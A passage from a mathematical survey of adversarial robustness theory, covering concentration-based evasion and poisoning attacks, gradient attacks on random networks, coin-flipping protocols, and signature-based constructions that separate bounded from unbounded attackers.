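The 2025 paper therefore answers the question that Etesami and colleagues had left open, provided the attacker may fail on a fixed share of inputs. A gap remains for failure rates δ that shrink with n. Once δ is below about 1/√n, the old bound of order n^(1/4) is smaller, up to logarithms, but it is still far from what a computationally unbounded attacker can achieve.

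### The sphere and the cube

MUCIO does not apply directly to random points on a sphere, because their coordinates are not independent (the squares must add up to a constant). But a Gaussian vector points in a uniformly random direction, so Etesami and colleagues scale a point on the unit sphere to the random length of a Gaussian vector, search among Gaussian vectors and rescale the result to length 1. The target set for the search is all vectors of typical length whose direction is in S.

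Because rescaling divides distances by about √n, the bound on the unit sphere is of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. (The last line of the published proof has n^(1/4), but the theorem states the correct exponent.) For n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas an attacker with unlimited computation needs only about 0.005 for ε = δ = 0.01.

Beigi and colleagues improve this result too. They give the point a random length of at least the sphere's radius, because projecting two points from outside a sphere onto it never increases the distance between them. On a sphere of radius √n, their bound on the average distance is √(2 · ln(1/ε)) + 1.52. For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is about 0.0046 when rescaled to the unit sphere.

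The simplest reduction in their paper covers uniformly random points in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. Applying the normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives an exactly uniform point in the cube, and applying the inverse of Φ recovers the vector, so ν and b are both zero. Φ also never increases distances, so the average bound of about 3 for a 1% target set carries over from Gaussian inputs to the cube.

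### Attackers who can see the weights

All of these algorithms treat the classifier as a black box, so they need enormous numbers of queries. An attacker who knows the weights of a neural network can compute the gradient, the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. For several kinds of network with random weights, researchers have proved that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example.

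A linear classifier shows why. Its output is the sign of w · x, where w is a random Gaussian vector and x is an input with d coordinates and length √d. The distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is |w · x|/‖w‖, which is distributed approximately like the absolute value of a standard normal variable and has a median of about 0.67. For d = 10,000 the input has length 100, so half of the time a change of less than 0.7% of its length flips the label. The gradient of w · x with respect to x is w, so the shortest path to the boundary runs along the gradient or directly against it.

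*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that random networks with one hidden layer behave in nearly the same way. For an input of length √d, the output is at most a constant and the gradient has at least constant length. The gradient stays almost the same within any distance much smaller than √d, so the network is nearly linear around the input. A gradient step of constant length therefore flips the sign of the output with high probability. ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, even have a direction that depends only on the weights and works for almost any input.

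Their theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow more slowly than exponentially in d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends it to any fixed number of layers, with a perturbation of order 1/√d relative to the input's length. The constant factor in that perturbation size grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

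Montanari and Wu (2023) removed the limit on width in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. They proved that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input, and this is enough for the attack.

Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, have since followed the same pattern. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that small adversarial perturbations exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) then showed that one gradient step finds them, again at a distance of order 1/√d relative to the input's length. This second result holds for networks of constant depth whose width does not grow too quickly from layer to layer. This distance is essentially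 the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires it.

Unlike the evasion theorem, these theorems fix the input and choose the network at random. They also define a successful attack as one that changes the network's output, so the attacker needs no true labels. The attack's running time differs too, since computing a gradient takes about as long as running the network a few times.

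The main limitation is that the weights are random, as they are before training. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) lists results for trained networks, but these cover special cases, such as training in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. Bubeck and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples can make networks fairly robust to single gradient steps, although attacks with several steps still succeed against networks trained only to resist single steps. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time therefore does not help the defender of a random network, but there is no equally general theorem for trained networks.

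### Moving a function to its mean

McDiarmid's inequality concerns the values of a function instead of the size of a set. Etesami and colleagues prove a computational version, in which an algorithm changes an input to lower the function's value to its mean or slightly above it.

Reaching the mean is easy for the number of heads in a run of coin flips, because the algorithm can turn heads into tails until the count is right. It can be hard for a function that the algorithm can only query. If a function is 0 on a rare set and 1 elsewhere, its mean is just below 1, and only points in the rare set have values at or below it, so reaching the mean is the same problem as finding a point in that set.

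Let cᵢ be the most that changing coordinate i can change the function, and let c be the square root of the sum of their squares. The target set S contains all inputs on which the function is at most m + tc, where m is its mean and t is small. By McDiarmid's inequality, S has probability at least 1 − e^(−2t²), which is about 2t². MUCIO then searches for S with the cᵢ as the costs of changing the coordinates. Its tail bound limits the total cost, and therefore also the change in the function, to a constant times

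c · √ln(1/(tδ)).

(The published theorem has an undefined m in place of c².)

When n = 10,000 and every cᵢ is 1, c is 100. Taking t = 0.005 makes S the set of inputs where the function is at most 0.5 above its mean, which has probability at least 0.005%. MUCIO reaches S from 99% of inputs with at most 762 changes.

The algorithm may overshoot and end far below the mean. If the original value was above the mean, the algorithm can undo its changes one at a time. Each step changes the function by at most 1, so at some point along the way its value is within 1 of the mean. For inputs that start too low, the same method works on the negative of the function.

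This gives a constructive account of concentration, since a path of at most 762 changes to a value near the mean proves that the original value was not far from the mean. It does not prove McDiarmid's inequality independently, because it relies on the inequality to guarantee that S is large enough to find.

### Talagrand's convex distance

Some functions are much more concentrated than McDiarmid's inequality suggests, because the coordinates that matter depend on the input. An earlier inequality of Talagrand's covers such cases using the weighted Hamming distance, with the weights αᵢ scaled as before. Pollard's *A note on Talagrand's convex hull concentration inequality* simplifies the proof.

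For all but a fraction δ of inputs, and for any choice of costs, even one that depends on the whole input, some point of S is within a total cost of 2√(n · ln(1/(εδ))). MUCIO's strict budget has the same formula, but MUCIO's costs may depend only on earlier coordinates.

The obstacle is in the bound on drift. MUCIO uses αᵢ to set its threshold for coordinate i, and the proof requires xᵢ to be a fresh random value once the threshold is known, so that xᵢ leaves the partial expectation unchanged on average. This can fail if αᵢ depends on xᵢ or on later coordinates. An opponent could make αᵢ large exactly when xᵢ is unfavourable. MUCIO would then tend to keep such values, and the partial expectation could fall steadily. Seeing the whole input in advance, as an attacker can in an evasion attack, does not fix the proof.

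Talagrand's inequality implies a bound on the Euclidean distance to a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Equivalence of concentration inequalities for linear and non-linear functions* (2010) states this bound for inputs whose n coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a convex set contains 1% of these inputs, 99% of them are within a distance of 8.6 of the set, however large n is. For n = 10,000, MUCIO's bound of 607 changes gives a weaker bound of about 49 on this distance.

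An attacker with an explicit description of a convex set can find the set's closest point without an algorithmic Talagrand inequality. This is a convex program, which standard methods solve efficiently, as *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) explains for a related problem. An attacker with only a membership oracle still lacks a search that achieves Talagrand's bound for arbitrary sets and costs. Beigi and colleagues describe one of their results as an algorithmic version of Talagrand's inequality, but they mean his transport inequality for Gaussian inputs, so their work does not provide such a search.

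## Attacks on training data and on coin-flipping protocols

MUCIO fixes the coordinates one at a time without using later ones, so it can also attack a sequence that is still being produced. The coordinates may be training examples that reach a learner one after another, or messages that parties to a protocol send in turn.

### Processes that respond to changes

Etesami and colleagues study an attacker who intervenes in a random process as it runs. At each step, the process draws a block of data that can depend on all the blocks before it. The attacker sees the block and either keeps it or uses one unit of budget to replace it with another value that could have occurred at that point. The process then continues from the attacker's choice, so one change can affect every later block.

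An urn example shows how much this can help the attacker. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball 10,000 times, each time returning it and adding another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting influence, and the final share of red draws is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker wants most draws to be red and can change a black draw to red before the new ball is added. Making the first six draws red takes 1.6 changes on average and at most six. The urn then holds seven red balls and one black ball, and the probability that most of the 10,000 draws will be red is 99.2%. An attacker who can only edit the finished record must be allowed up to about 4,900 changes to succeed as often.

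The general theorem has the same form as the one for product distributions. If an outcome has probability at least ε without interference, MUCIO can raise its probability to 1 − δ by replacing at most 2√(n · ln(1/(εδ))) of the n blocks, apart from estimation errors. The same proof works because it only requires each block to be a fresh random draw given the blocks already settled. However, the sampling oracle's task is harder because it must be able to continue the process from any starting sequence.

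### Replacing training examples

In a poisoning attack, the blocks are m training examples, each an independently drawn input with its true label. The target set S contains the training sets that lead to a bad outcome. To check whether a training set is in S, the attacker runs the learner on it and tests the resulting classifier.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove two theorems of this kind for deterministic learners that run in polynomial time:

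- **Higher error on a chosen input.** Suppose the hypothesis mislabels a particular input x for a share ε of training sets. The attacker can raise this share to 1 − δ.
- **Lower confidence.** A learner's confidence is the probability that its hypothesis has an error rate below some threshold r. Suppose the error rate is r or more for a share ε of training sets. The attacker can make it at least 0.99r for a share 1 − δ, so the confidence at this slightly lower threshold falls to δ or less.

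The factor 0.99 allows for the fact that the attacker can only estimate a hypothesis's error rate from samples.

In both cases, their average budget has the same formula as in their search for nearby errors, with m examples in place of n coordinates. It is of order √m when ε and δ are constants, but for ε = δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples it exceeds the size of the training set. Under MUCIO's strict budget, the attacker can raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 99% by replacing at most 607 of the 10,000 examples.

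The attacker only uses examples that the distribution could have produced, so all the replacements have correct labels and a defender cannot detect the attack by checking them. The attacker also decides on each example before seeing later ones, so the attack works on a learner that trains as its data arrive.

Correctly labeled examples can mislead a simple spam filter. Suppose the filter marks every email containing the word "invoice" as spam if most training emails with that word were spam. If 4.63% of all emails are spam with the word and 5.37% are genuine emails with it, a filter trained on 10,000 emails wrongly adopts this rule about 1% of the time. An attacker can replace genuine emails containing the word with real spam that contains it. Each replacement changes the difference between the two counts by two, and 74 replacements raise the probability of the error to about 99%. The theorem's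 607 is larger because it covers every deterministic learner and every bad outcome that the attacker can test efficiently.

The attack can make a rare outcome common, but it cannot produce an outcome that never occurs without it. If a learner's error rate is below 5% for 99% of training sets, the confidence theorem shows that an attacker can raise it to about 5%, but not that an attacker can raise it to 20%.

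The theorems require a deterministic learner because the attacker controls only the data. Suppose a learner flips its own coins after receiving the data and outputs a bad hypothesis with probability 1%, whatever the data are. No change to the training set can raise that probability.

True labels are easier to obtain here than in an evasion attack. The attacker needs them only for ordinary random inputs and for the chosen input x, so a large stock of labelled examples can supply them. But the attack requires more computation, because each query is a complete training run and the search takes about 2 × 10¹³ queries even for 10,000 coin flips. The result rules out a general defence that relies on limiting attackers to polynomial time, but an attacker could not carry out this search against a real learner.

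### Why earlier attacks needed more data

Earlier polynomial-time attacks used p-tampering, in which each training example becomes open to attack independently with probability p. The attacker can replace only those examples, and the replacements must again be correctly labelled. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody explain that these attacks needed to change a constant fraction of the data to raise the error on a chosen input to 50%.

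A p-tampering attacker is limited because chance decides which examples the attacker can change. Suppose the bad outcome depends only on the first training example and has a probability of 1%. The attacker can force it only if that example is open to attack. Raising the probability to 50% requires a p of about 49.5%, so nearly half the data must be open to attack. An attacker who can choose which examples to change needs to replace only the first one.

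*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* had reduced the number of replacements to order √m, but its attacker needed unlimited computing time and had to see the full training set first. The 2018 algorithm removed both requirements when the outcome has constant probability, and MUCIO extended the result to any non-negligible probability.

### Why robust learning remains possible

These attacks are consistent with a line of work in robust statistics, begun in 2016 by Diakonikolas and colleagues, that provides polynomial-time methods for accurate estimation even when an attacker has corrupted a small constant fraction of the data. Etesami and colleagues point out that these methods either estimate the parameters of a distribution or limit a classifier's overall error rate. The poisoning attack instead raises the probability of a particular bad outcome, which may hardly affect the error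 rate.

In the spam filter example, the attack raises the probability that the filter blocks a genuine email containing "invoice" from 1% to 99%. Errors on emails with the word rise much less, from 4.63% to 5.37% of all emails, because the filter mislabelled every spam email with the word before the attack. When it wrongly treats the word as a sign of spam, it mislabels every genuine email with the word instead.

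The confidence theorem concerns the overall error rate, but it does not contradict robust statistics either. It applies only if the error rate sometimes reaches r without an attack. Suppose a learner keeps its error rate below r at least half of the time, even when an attacker replaces 1,000 of 10,000 examples. By MUCIO's tail bound, the probability that its error rate reaches r without an attack is then at most about 3 in 100 billion. A robust learner can keep its error rate below r this often under such an attack if r is far enough above its usual error rate. The spam filter does so for r = 6%, if we count only errors on emails with the word, because neither of its two possible conclusions leads to that many errors.

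### Agreeing on a random bit

The same methods apply to an older problem in cryptography. In a coin-flipping protocol, n parties who don't trust each other try to agree on a random bit by broadcasting messages. In the majority protocol, each party broadcasts a fair coin flip, and the result is whichever side comes up more often. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial showed in 1985 that this protocol withstands on the order of √n corrupted parties, even if the attacker chooses them while the protocol runs. They conjectured that no protocol does better against such an attacker.

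A static attacker, who must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, is much weaker. Some protocols tolerate nearly n/2 corruptions by such an attacker. Most multi-round protocols of this kind first elect a leader, who then flips the coin. An adaptive attacker defeats them by waiting for the election and then corrupting the leader.

An ordinary adaptive attacker sees all earlier messages but must decide whether to corrupt a party before seeing that party's next message. *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park, 2015) introduced the strongly adaptive attacker, who reads each message before deciding whether to replace it. MUCIO is a strongly adaptive attacker. In a majority vote among 10,001 parties, such an attacker can force a chosen result with 99% probability by replacing 117 messages. An ordinary adaptive attacker needs to corrupt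 about 230 parties, because half of them would have sent the desired bit anyway.

In other protocols, reading messages before choosing whom to corrupt makes a much larger difference. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) describes a protocol in which each party sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. The result is 1 only if every party sends 1, which happens about 37% of the time. An ordinary attacker can force a 0 by corrupting one party, but even n/2 corruptions cannot raise the probability of a 1 above about 61%, because the attacker does not know who will send a 0. A strongly adaptive attacker replaces each 0 that appears. On average one party sends a 0, so four replacements are enough more than 99% of the time.

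The table lists the main attacks that use a number of corruptions of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Attack | Messages | Reads a message before corrupting its sender | Chooses the result | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks, 1989 | one fair coin flip per party | no | yes | no |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015 | one round, any length | yes | no | no |
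| Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2018 | one per party, any length | no | no | no |
| Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2018, simpler attack | one fair coin flip per party | no | yes | yes |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018, and Etesami and colleagues, 2019 | one per party, any length | yes | yes | yes |
| Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020 | any number per party | no | no | no |
| Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2024 revision | any number per party | yes | yes | no |

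Goldwasser and colleagues reduced long messages to single bits, which weakened the bound by logarithmic factors, and then applied the 1989 theorem. If all parties speak in one round, their messages are independent, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar bound without those factors and lets the attacker choose the result. The inequality does not cover protocols in which later messages depend on earlier ones.

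Tauman Kalai and colleagues attacked coin-flipping protocols with long messages, as long as each party speaks once. Their attack takes exponential time because it works recursively through every possible course of the protocol. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted the simpler attack on single-bit messages and let the attacker read each message before deciding whether to change it. Their attack handles long messages in polynomial time and still lets the attacker choose the result.

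The polynomial-time attack must sample possible continuations of a protocol from any point. This is easy if the parties broadcast all the randomness they use, but it may be infeasible if their messages depend on secrets that the public messages do not reveal. The theorem therefore does not show that every protocol is vulnerable to a polynomial-time attacker.

These results show that majority is close to optimal against strongly adaptive attackers. In any protocol where 10,000 parties each send one message and both results are equally likely, 460 replacements are enough to force a chosen result with 99% probability, by MUCIO's tail bound. About 117 are enough against majority, so no such protocol can require more than about four times as many as majority does.

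### Attackers with only a few corruptions

MUCIO's tail bound guarantees nothing when the budget is much smaller than √n. In 2021, Etesami and colleagues proved that even one replacement helps. They used an additive rule, which replaces a message with the best available one whenever doing so raises the probability of the desired result by at least λ.

Let μ be the probability of the desired result without an attack, and set λ = μ/√n. With no limit on replacements, this attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. An attacker who can make only one replacement behaves the same as the unlimited attacker until it makes that replacement. So in at least 86% of runs, the limited attacker either gets the desired result without intervening or makes its replacement. The first case has probability at most μ, so the second has probability at least 0.86 − μ. The total gain is therefore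 at least λ · (0.86 − μ).

Repeating this argument for each further replacement gives a bound for any budget k. The table gives this bound for protocols with 10,000 messages in which the desired result starts with a probability of 50%. The last column shows the most an attacker can achieve against majority.

| Replacements | Guaranteed against every protocol | Maximum against majority |
|---|---|---|
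| 1 | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| 100 | 64.4% | 97.7% |

The same guarantee applies to poisoning, where an attacker replaces k training examples, or k batches if each party supplies one batch of data.

### Parties that speak many times

The conjecture covers protocols in which parties can speak any number of times, a case that stayed open until 2020. Such protocols can have far more messages than parties, and the attacker has to decide which parties to corrupt without knowing how much influence they will have later.

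A protocol can also penalise suspicious behaviour. Suppose 10,000 parties take turns to send 10,000 coin flips each, and the majority of all 100 million flips decides the result. If a party sends an unusually long run of ones, the protocol ignores its later flips, so a corrupted party that sent only ones would soon lose its influence.

Haitner and Karidi-Heller solve this with a gentle attack, in which each corrupted party sends a 1 about 50.5% of the time. This adds 50 ones to the party's total on average, which is one standard deviation and hard to distinguish from luck. With 233 corrupted parties, the overall total rises by about 11,650, or 2.33 standard deviations, which is enough to make the result 1 about 99% of the time.

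The gentle attack can fail if a single message could sharply reduce the probability of a 1. The attacker therefore starts by trying to force a 0, corrupting each party that could send such a message and sending it. After enough repetitions, either the result is nearly always 0, or such opportunities have become rare and the gentle attack can force a 1. The protocol determines which happens, so the attacker cannot choose the result. If the protocol's messages are easy to sample, the search for these damaging messages is the only step that takes more than polynomial time.

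In the 2024 revision, Haitner and Karidi-Heller show that a strongly adaptive attacker can choose the result. The attacker waits until a party is about to send a damaging message, then replaces that message with a harmless one. These replacements only raise the probability of a 1, so the attacker never has to accept a 0.

The 2020 theorem settles the conjecture up to logarithmic factors, but only for extremely large n. In both the 2020 and 2024 theorems, the attacker's failure probability falls roughly as 1/log log n. Ignoring constants, it reaches 1% only when n is about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Haitner and Karidi-Heller leave open whether the failure probability can fall much faster, as it does for attacks on majority.

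These results also apply to training data from many sources. If each of 10,000 sources sends all its data in one batch, MUCIO can treat the batches as blocks, and corrupting 607 sources raises the probability of an outcome from 1% to 99%. With only 100 sources, MUCIO's limit is 61 corrupted sources, well over half. If the n sources keep contributing in turn, the 2024 theorem shows that an attacker still needs to corrupt at most order √n of them, up to logarithmic factors, however many examples each source provides. That attacker has unlimited computing time, so the theorem does not provide a polynomial-time poisoning attack.

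## Classifiers that only unbounded attackers can fool

When the coordinates of an input depend on each other, limiting the attacker to polynomial time can make a classifier much harder to fool. Garg and colleagues start from any classifier that has adversarial examples and build a related task on which polynomial-time attackers cannot use them, if digital signatures are secure. An unbounded attacker with a slightly larger budget still fools the classifier at least as often as on the original task.

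### The rules of the game

In the game that Garg and colleagues use to define robustness, the challenger gives the attacker the label y as well as the fresh input x. The attacker can also draw further examples, and the classifier may reject an input instead of labelling it. The attacker wins in either of two cases:

- The attacker leaves x unchanged, and the classifier rejects or mislabels it.
- The attacker returns a different input within the budget, and the classifier gives it a label other than y.

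Rejecting a changed input counts as a success for the classifier, because it has detected the tampering. Rejecting an unchanged input counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would have an adversarial risk of zero.

The rules compare the output with the original label, so they follow the corrupted-instance definition. If the learner is efficient and examples are easy to generate, the challenger also runs in polynomial time. Anyone who claims to have an attack can then prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning too often.

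### Signing the input

A digital signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. The first generates a secret key and a matching public key. The second uses the secret key to sign a message. The third uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a message.

The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who knows the public key and has seen a valid signature on one message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message. An unbounded attacker can always forge a signature by trying every string until one passes the check. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on such functions.

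Take any task with inputs x and a classifier h. In a first version of the new task, each input consists of x and a signature on x. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise outputs h(x).

Suppose the attacker has found a point x′ near x that h mislabels. The signature on x is not valid for x′, and a polynomial-time attacker cannot produce one that is. Finding a second signature on x would not help, because the classifier would still output h(x). An unbounded attacker can search for a signature on x′ and submit it with x′. If signatures are short, replacing the signature changes few additional bits.

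This version has two defects. First, the classifier needs the public key, but a learner normally receives only examples. If the learner could receive extra information, it could just be given a robust classifier. Second, only someone with the secret key can generate new examples.

### A key pair for every input

Garg and colleagues remove both defects by generating a fresh key pair for each input and including the public key in the input. Anyone can then generate examples, but an attacker can now generate a key pair, sign x′ with the new secret key, and replace the public key in the input.

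An error-correcting code prevents this by turning a message into a longer string from which a decoder can recover the message even after a limited number of changes. The simplest code repeats each bit many times and decodes by majority vote. Better codes tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the string, while making it longer than the message by only a constant factor. If the input contains the public key in encoded form, an attacker must change many bits to replace the key.

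Each input in the final task therefore consists of x, a signature on x, and the encoded public key. The classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise.

### The gap between the two attackers

Let α be the error rate of h on the original task, and let β be its adversarial risk when an unbounded attacker may change b bits of x. Let ℓ be the length of a signature and t the number of changes that the code tolerates. Then, for the new classifier:

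- with budget t, the computational adversarial risk is at most α plus a negligible amount;
- with budget b + ℓ, the adversarial risk is at least β.

If the encoded key has n bits, t is a constant fraction of n, while ℓ can be as small as a power of log n.

To prove the first bound, we consider a polynomial-time attacker with budget t. The key in the changed input still decodes to the original key. If the attacker leaves x unchanged, the classifier either rejects the input or outputs h(x), which is wrong with probability α. If the attacker changes x and the classifier accepts, the attacker has forged a signature. An attacker who won noticeably more often than α would therefore break the signature scheme. This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's whole program, because the program contains no secret.

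For the second bound, the unbounded attacker changes b bits of x to reach a point that h mislabels, then finds a valid signature by exhaustive search. Replacing the old signature changes at most ℓ more bits.

As an example, let x be a run of 10,000 fair coin flips and let h err on 1% of runs. Suppose public keys have 256 bits and signatures have 512, as in some widely used schemes. A standard code can spread the key over 20,000 bits and tolerate 2,000 changes. The same proof works under the error-region definition if the true label depends only on x. By McDiarmid's inequality, 99% of runs are within 303 changes of an error, so an unbounded attacker succeeds on 99% of inputs with 815 changes. A polynomial-time attacker succeeds on only about 1%, even with 2,000 changes. (If the attacker can query true labels that no efficient program computes, the signature scheme must also be secure against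 attackers with that access.)

A polynomial-time attacker can still find the errors of h. It can ignore the signature and apply MUCIO to x alone. For 99% of inputs, 607 changes are then enough to reach a run that h mislabels, but the attacker cannot get the new classifier to accept that run.

The unbounded attacker needs enormous computing power here, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible signatures. For large n, however, the search can take much less than exponential time. If signatures have (log₂ n)² bits, there are n^(log₂ n) of them, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Signatures this short require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. With ordinary one-way functions, the construction works with signatures of about n^0.1 bits, whose share of the input still shrinks toward zero as n grows.

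### The cost of rejecting inputs

The signature prevents wrong labels, but changing a single bit of x almost always leads to a rejection, so an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer needs to change just one bit. A random transmission error has the same effect. Garg and colleagues point out that some systems, such as one that reads traffic signs, cannot refuse to answer.

The classifier h itself also does not become more robust. The theorem keeps the original task fixed while the encoded key grows, so the budget t eventually exceeds the length of x. A polynomial-time attacker may then replace all of x and still fail, so the guarantee does not depend on how well h handles small changes.

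### A classifier that always answers

A second construction by Garg and colleagues does without rejection. There are two equally likely labels, and each input again has three parts:

- a message in encoded form;
- n copies of a string of ℓ bits;
- a public key in encoded form.

The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid, so it makes no errors on unchanged inputs.

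Let t again be the number of changes that the codes tolerate. An attacker with budget t cannot replace the message or the key. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil all n copies, which takes at least n changes, more than t. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs a valid signature, which a computationally bounded attacker can forge only with negligible probability. The computational adversarial risk is therefore negligible. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature and write it over one copy, which takes at most ℓ changes. This works on every input with label 0, so the classifier outputs 1 on every input and the adversarial risk is 1/2.

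This version does not build on an existing task, because the label only records whether a signature is valid. The gap also disappears if the defender changes the classifier slightly, so that it outputs 1 only when more than half of the copies are valid. Any attacker, even an unbounded one, then has to alter about n/2 copies to change the output. Since t is smaller than n/2, no attacker with budget t can succeed, so the defender does not need computational hardness to be fully robust on this task.

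Garg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the main theorem. The theorem concerns a particular classifier and does not rule out another one for the same task that resists every attacker. If small changes never alter the true label, the true labelling is such a classifier, although it may be hard to learn. They address this limitation with a corollary about tasks on which no efficient learner can find a classifier that resists unbounded attackers.

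### Why MUCIO does not break the construction

The evasion theorem requires independent coordinates, but here the signature depends on both x and the key. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that when coordinates are dependent, a search that estimates partial expectations has to redraw each later coordinate given the changed values before it. How the search fails depends on the order of the parts.

Suppose the key comes first, followed by x and the signature. If MUCIO changes a bit of x, it must then redraw the signature so that it is valid for the new x under the existing key, which would amount to forgery.

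If x comes first, MUCIO can easily redraw by generating a new key pair and signing the changed x. But the new encoded key will almost certainly be far from the old one. In the example with 10,000 coin flips, the code tolerates 2,000 changes, so any two encoded keys must differ in more than 4,000 places. The result is a valid input that h mislabels, but it is well outside the budget.

Signing does not protect against an attacker who intervenes while the input is still being produced, as in the random processes that Etesami and colleagues study. Such an attacker could change 607 coin flips before the signing step, and the process would sign the altered run. Similarly, a camera that signs its photographs offers no protection against someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera takes the picture.

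### Any such gap requires hard problems

Signatures are one way to create a gap between the two attackers. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that every such gap implies that some problems are hard on average. They assume that an efficient learner produces the classifier and that an efficient algorithm can generate examples. There is a gap when polynomial-time attackers win the game with probability at most α, unbounded attackers win with probability at least β, and β − α is non-negligible.

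The theorem concerns Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Finding such an assignment is a standard NP problem, meaning that its solutions are easy to check. By the theorem, an efficient algorithm can then generate formulas that are almost always satisfiable, but polynomial-time algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding a satisfying assignment.

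The proof has three steps:

1. **Turn the game into a formula.** Train a classifier h and draw an input x with label y. An efficient program can check whether a given x′ would win the game. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a formula of polynomial size can express this check, so that its solutions correspond to the winning inputs. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm can solve it with probability at most about α.
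2. **Combine many formulas.** Generate k = n/(β − α)² formulas and ask for solutions to at least a share (α + β)/2 of them. By the Chernoff bound, this is possible except with probability at most e^(−n/4). An efficient algorithm solves at most a share α on average. Otherwise, one could solve a new formula too often by hiding it at a random position among k − 1 others. By Markov's inequality, the algorithm reaches the required share with probability at most 2α/(α + β).
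3. **Repeat.** Generate many such collections and ask for solutions to all of them. A result that goes back to Andrew Yao in 1982 shows that an efficient algorithm's chance of success becomes negligible. The whole problem still almost always has a solution.

If α is 1% and β is 99%, an efficient algorithm succeeds on a single collection with probability at most 2%, even before the third step.

Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap also implies that one-way functions exist. That would be a stronger conclusion, because a one-way function lets someone generate a hard problem together with its solution, whereas the formulas in the proof come without solutions.

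The proof only works for attackers who know the classifier's program, because the formula contains that program. In the game as defined, attackers can only query the classifier, and a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can then exist without any hard problem. Suppose a learner picks a random 100-bit password and outputs a classifier that errs only on inputs ending in that password. If inputs are uniformly random bits, an unbounded attacker always succeeds with at most 100 changes, while an attacker limited to a trillion queries has about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of finding the password. But anyone who can read the program can read the password and attack immediately. The converse therefore holds only for attackers who can read the program. The signature construction is secure against these attackers too.

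### Natural tasks

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is artificial. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a defender at all. They also argue that there are exponentially many ways to change a high-dimensional input, so more natural tasks may have a similar gap between what bounded and unbounded attackers can find.

The first reply is sound, since a single example is enough to show that polynomial-time attackers are not always as strong as unbounded ones. The second is weaker, because inputs from product distributions also have exponentially many neighbours, yet MUCIO finds errors among them in polynomial time. A large search space protects the defender only if the attacker has no shortcut through it, and photographs, unlike signature schemes, are not designed to rule out shortcuts.

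Experiments suggest that unbounded attackers have little advantage against small neural networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared seven fast attacks with an exact solver that finds the nearest adversarial example. They used more than 2,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They measured distance by the largest change to any coordinate and counted any change in the network's output as a success. The nearest adversarial example that any of the fast attacks found for an image was, on average, 4.1% farther away than the true nearest one on MNIST and 2.2% farther on CIFAR10. With faster settings, the attacks did about equally well and took around eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

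These networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver is too slow for larger ones. Marro and Lombardi also excluded cases where the solver could not establish the exact minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR10. The excluded cases may be the ones where fast attacks do worst. The results are therefore good evidence against a large gap on small networks, but little evidence about larger ones.

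Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a neural network is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. Their proof builds a network that computes a given Boolean formula, so finding an adversarial example means satisfying the formula. This result does not protect networks in practice, because training may never produce such a network and a defender needs the search to be hard for nearly every input, not just a few.

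They also propose a defence called Counter-Attack that can be added to any classifier. It searches for adversarial examples within distance r of each input and rejects the input if it finds one. If an attacker changes the classifier's output by moving x by at most r, the original x is within r of the new input and has a different output, so an exact search always rejects the new input. An attacker with a larger budget has to find a point that has the wrong output and no point with a different output within distance r. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this is harder in the worst case than the defender's search.

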